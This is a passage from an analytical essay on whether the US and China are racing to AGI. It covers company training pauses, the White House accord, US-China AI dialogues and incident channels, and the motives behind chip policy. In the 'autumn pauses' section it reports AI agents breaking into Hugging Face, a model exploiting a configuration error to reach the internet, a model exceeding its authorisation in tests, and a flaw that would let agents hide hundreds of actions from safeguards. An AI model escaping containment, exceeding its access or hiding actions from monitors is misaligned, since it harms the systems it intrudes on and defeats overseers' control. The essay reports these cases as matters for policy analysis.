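It is less clear that China had much to do with it. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, a few miles away. China's role in an earlier case is similarly unclear. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, which was a day before Google's annual developer conference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite another broken promise at OpenAI, which had pledged a fifth of its computing power to its team for controlling superintelligence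 but reportedly never provided it. OpenAI could as easily have withheld it because it was short of chips for paying customers.

In September 2026 Trump agreed with Xi to set up an alert system for AI incidents, but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had publicly rejected guardrails earlier that month, and the Associated Press reported that he said after the summit that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". If that was his real reason, the belief that China was close behind kept the United States from adopting some safety rules. He might also have opposed them without China, since he opposes regulation in many industries that have no significant Chinese rival.

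### The autumn pauses

OpenAI's conduct suggests the opposite. It stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. Eight days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in tests.

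OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between machines and reach the internet. OpenAI patched these flaws and restarted training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

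So a leading company will stop, even with rivals, when the danger is concrete and falls on the company itself. But these pauses may be weak evidence of how companies would respond to the larger risk. They fit Tan's model, in which a penalty that falls on the racer alone can deter it but a bigger shared catastrophe cannot. OpenAI faced lawsuits, angry customers and congressional investigators if its agents broke into anything else. Eleven days is also a short pause, and shelving a release does not stop a company from using the model internally.

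OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. In the meantime, anyone in Beijing relying on public statements would have believed that OpenAI was still paused, and a Chinese company that had paused in return would have been doing so alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, a week before that incident. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. But Anthropic committed only to embedding the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that step. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. These executives behaved like players in RAND's coordination game, who are willing to slow down if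 the others do but not to go first.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a similar agreement, the White House accord. This voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee at each company. It has no legal force and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. It could still help, since outside auditors might eventually give each company a reason to believe what the others say about their safeguards.

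### From the September dialogue to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. The two governments held new talks in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited the White House on the 24th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two resulting statements, which differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, to meet again in November and to create a channel for reporting incidents.

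Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an incident channel to work, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

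Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This could be worth more than the channel, because better tests would reduce the danger whatever pace each country chose. Neither side would have to trust the other, though explaining how to find a dangerous capability also reveals something about how to build one.

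Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed global regulation of AI. The next day, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence might be "too super". He gave no details. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved.

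The Chinese account was less detailed. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. The article adds that Xi and Biden had agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. If Bessent is right, the new understanding extends that promise to other major operations. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

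None of these agreements slows the development of AI or would let one government know whether the other had sped up, which is the information that makes restraint possible in RAND's repeated game. But they do weaken the simplest version of the claim that racing states cannot cooperate, because a president who says that whoever wins SI wins has also agreed to manage some of its dangers with a rival. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want joint control of the risks while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent said nearly the same, though Beijing would presumably prefer to have the advantage itself.

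The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree an international pact on AI by November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which draws on reporting by Politico. He would need the support of both the United States and China for such a pact.

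### Why the same acts fit different motives

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing to AGI if its main reason for what it does in AI is to get there before others. By that definition, building a data centre doesn't show whether a country is racing. Companies that want profit, officials who want factories and leaders who fear a rival's AGI would all build one, and would all object to rules that delayed it.

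A few of the acts in this record separate the motives better.

| Act | Fear that a rival will soon have AGI | Industrial policy | Commercial gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US bans sales of its best chips to China | Expected | Possible | Unexpected |
| The US sells China second-tier chips for a share of revenue | Unexpected | Possible | Expected |
| China orders few of those chips | Unexpected | Expected | Unexpected |
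| Chinese companies publish their models' weights | Unexpected | Expected | Expected |

The ban on the best chips is the strongest sign of real fear in Washington, since it reduces American companies' sales. But a government can fear ordinary military AI, such as better targeting or hacking, without believing in AGI. The other three acts are hard to reconcile with a belief that the contest will be over in a few years.

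The categories also don't account for disagreement within a country. Lutnick and Bessent disagreed publicly about chips, and the final policy gave each of them something he wanted. Chinese regulators may want self-reliance, while DeepSeek's engineers may want AGI and be willing to buy American chips to build it. One person can also act from both sincere belief and self-interest. An executive who tells Congress that China must not win may believe it, and may be right, but may also want a cheaper electricity connection.

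Future conduct could be more revealing. If Beijing bought every foreign chip it could, told Chinese companies to stop publishing model weights and put their computing power under one programme, a policy of promoting AI adoption would no longer plausibly explain its actions. The equivalent for Washington would be to stop all sales of AI chips to China and take control of American companies' best models, at a cost no shareholder would choose.
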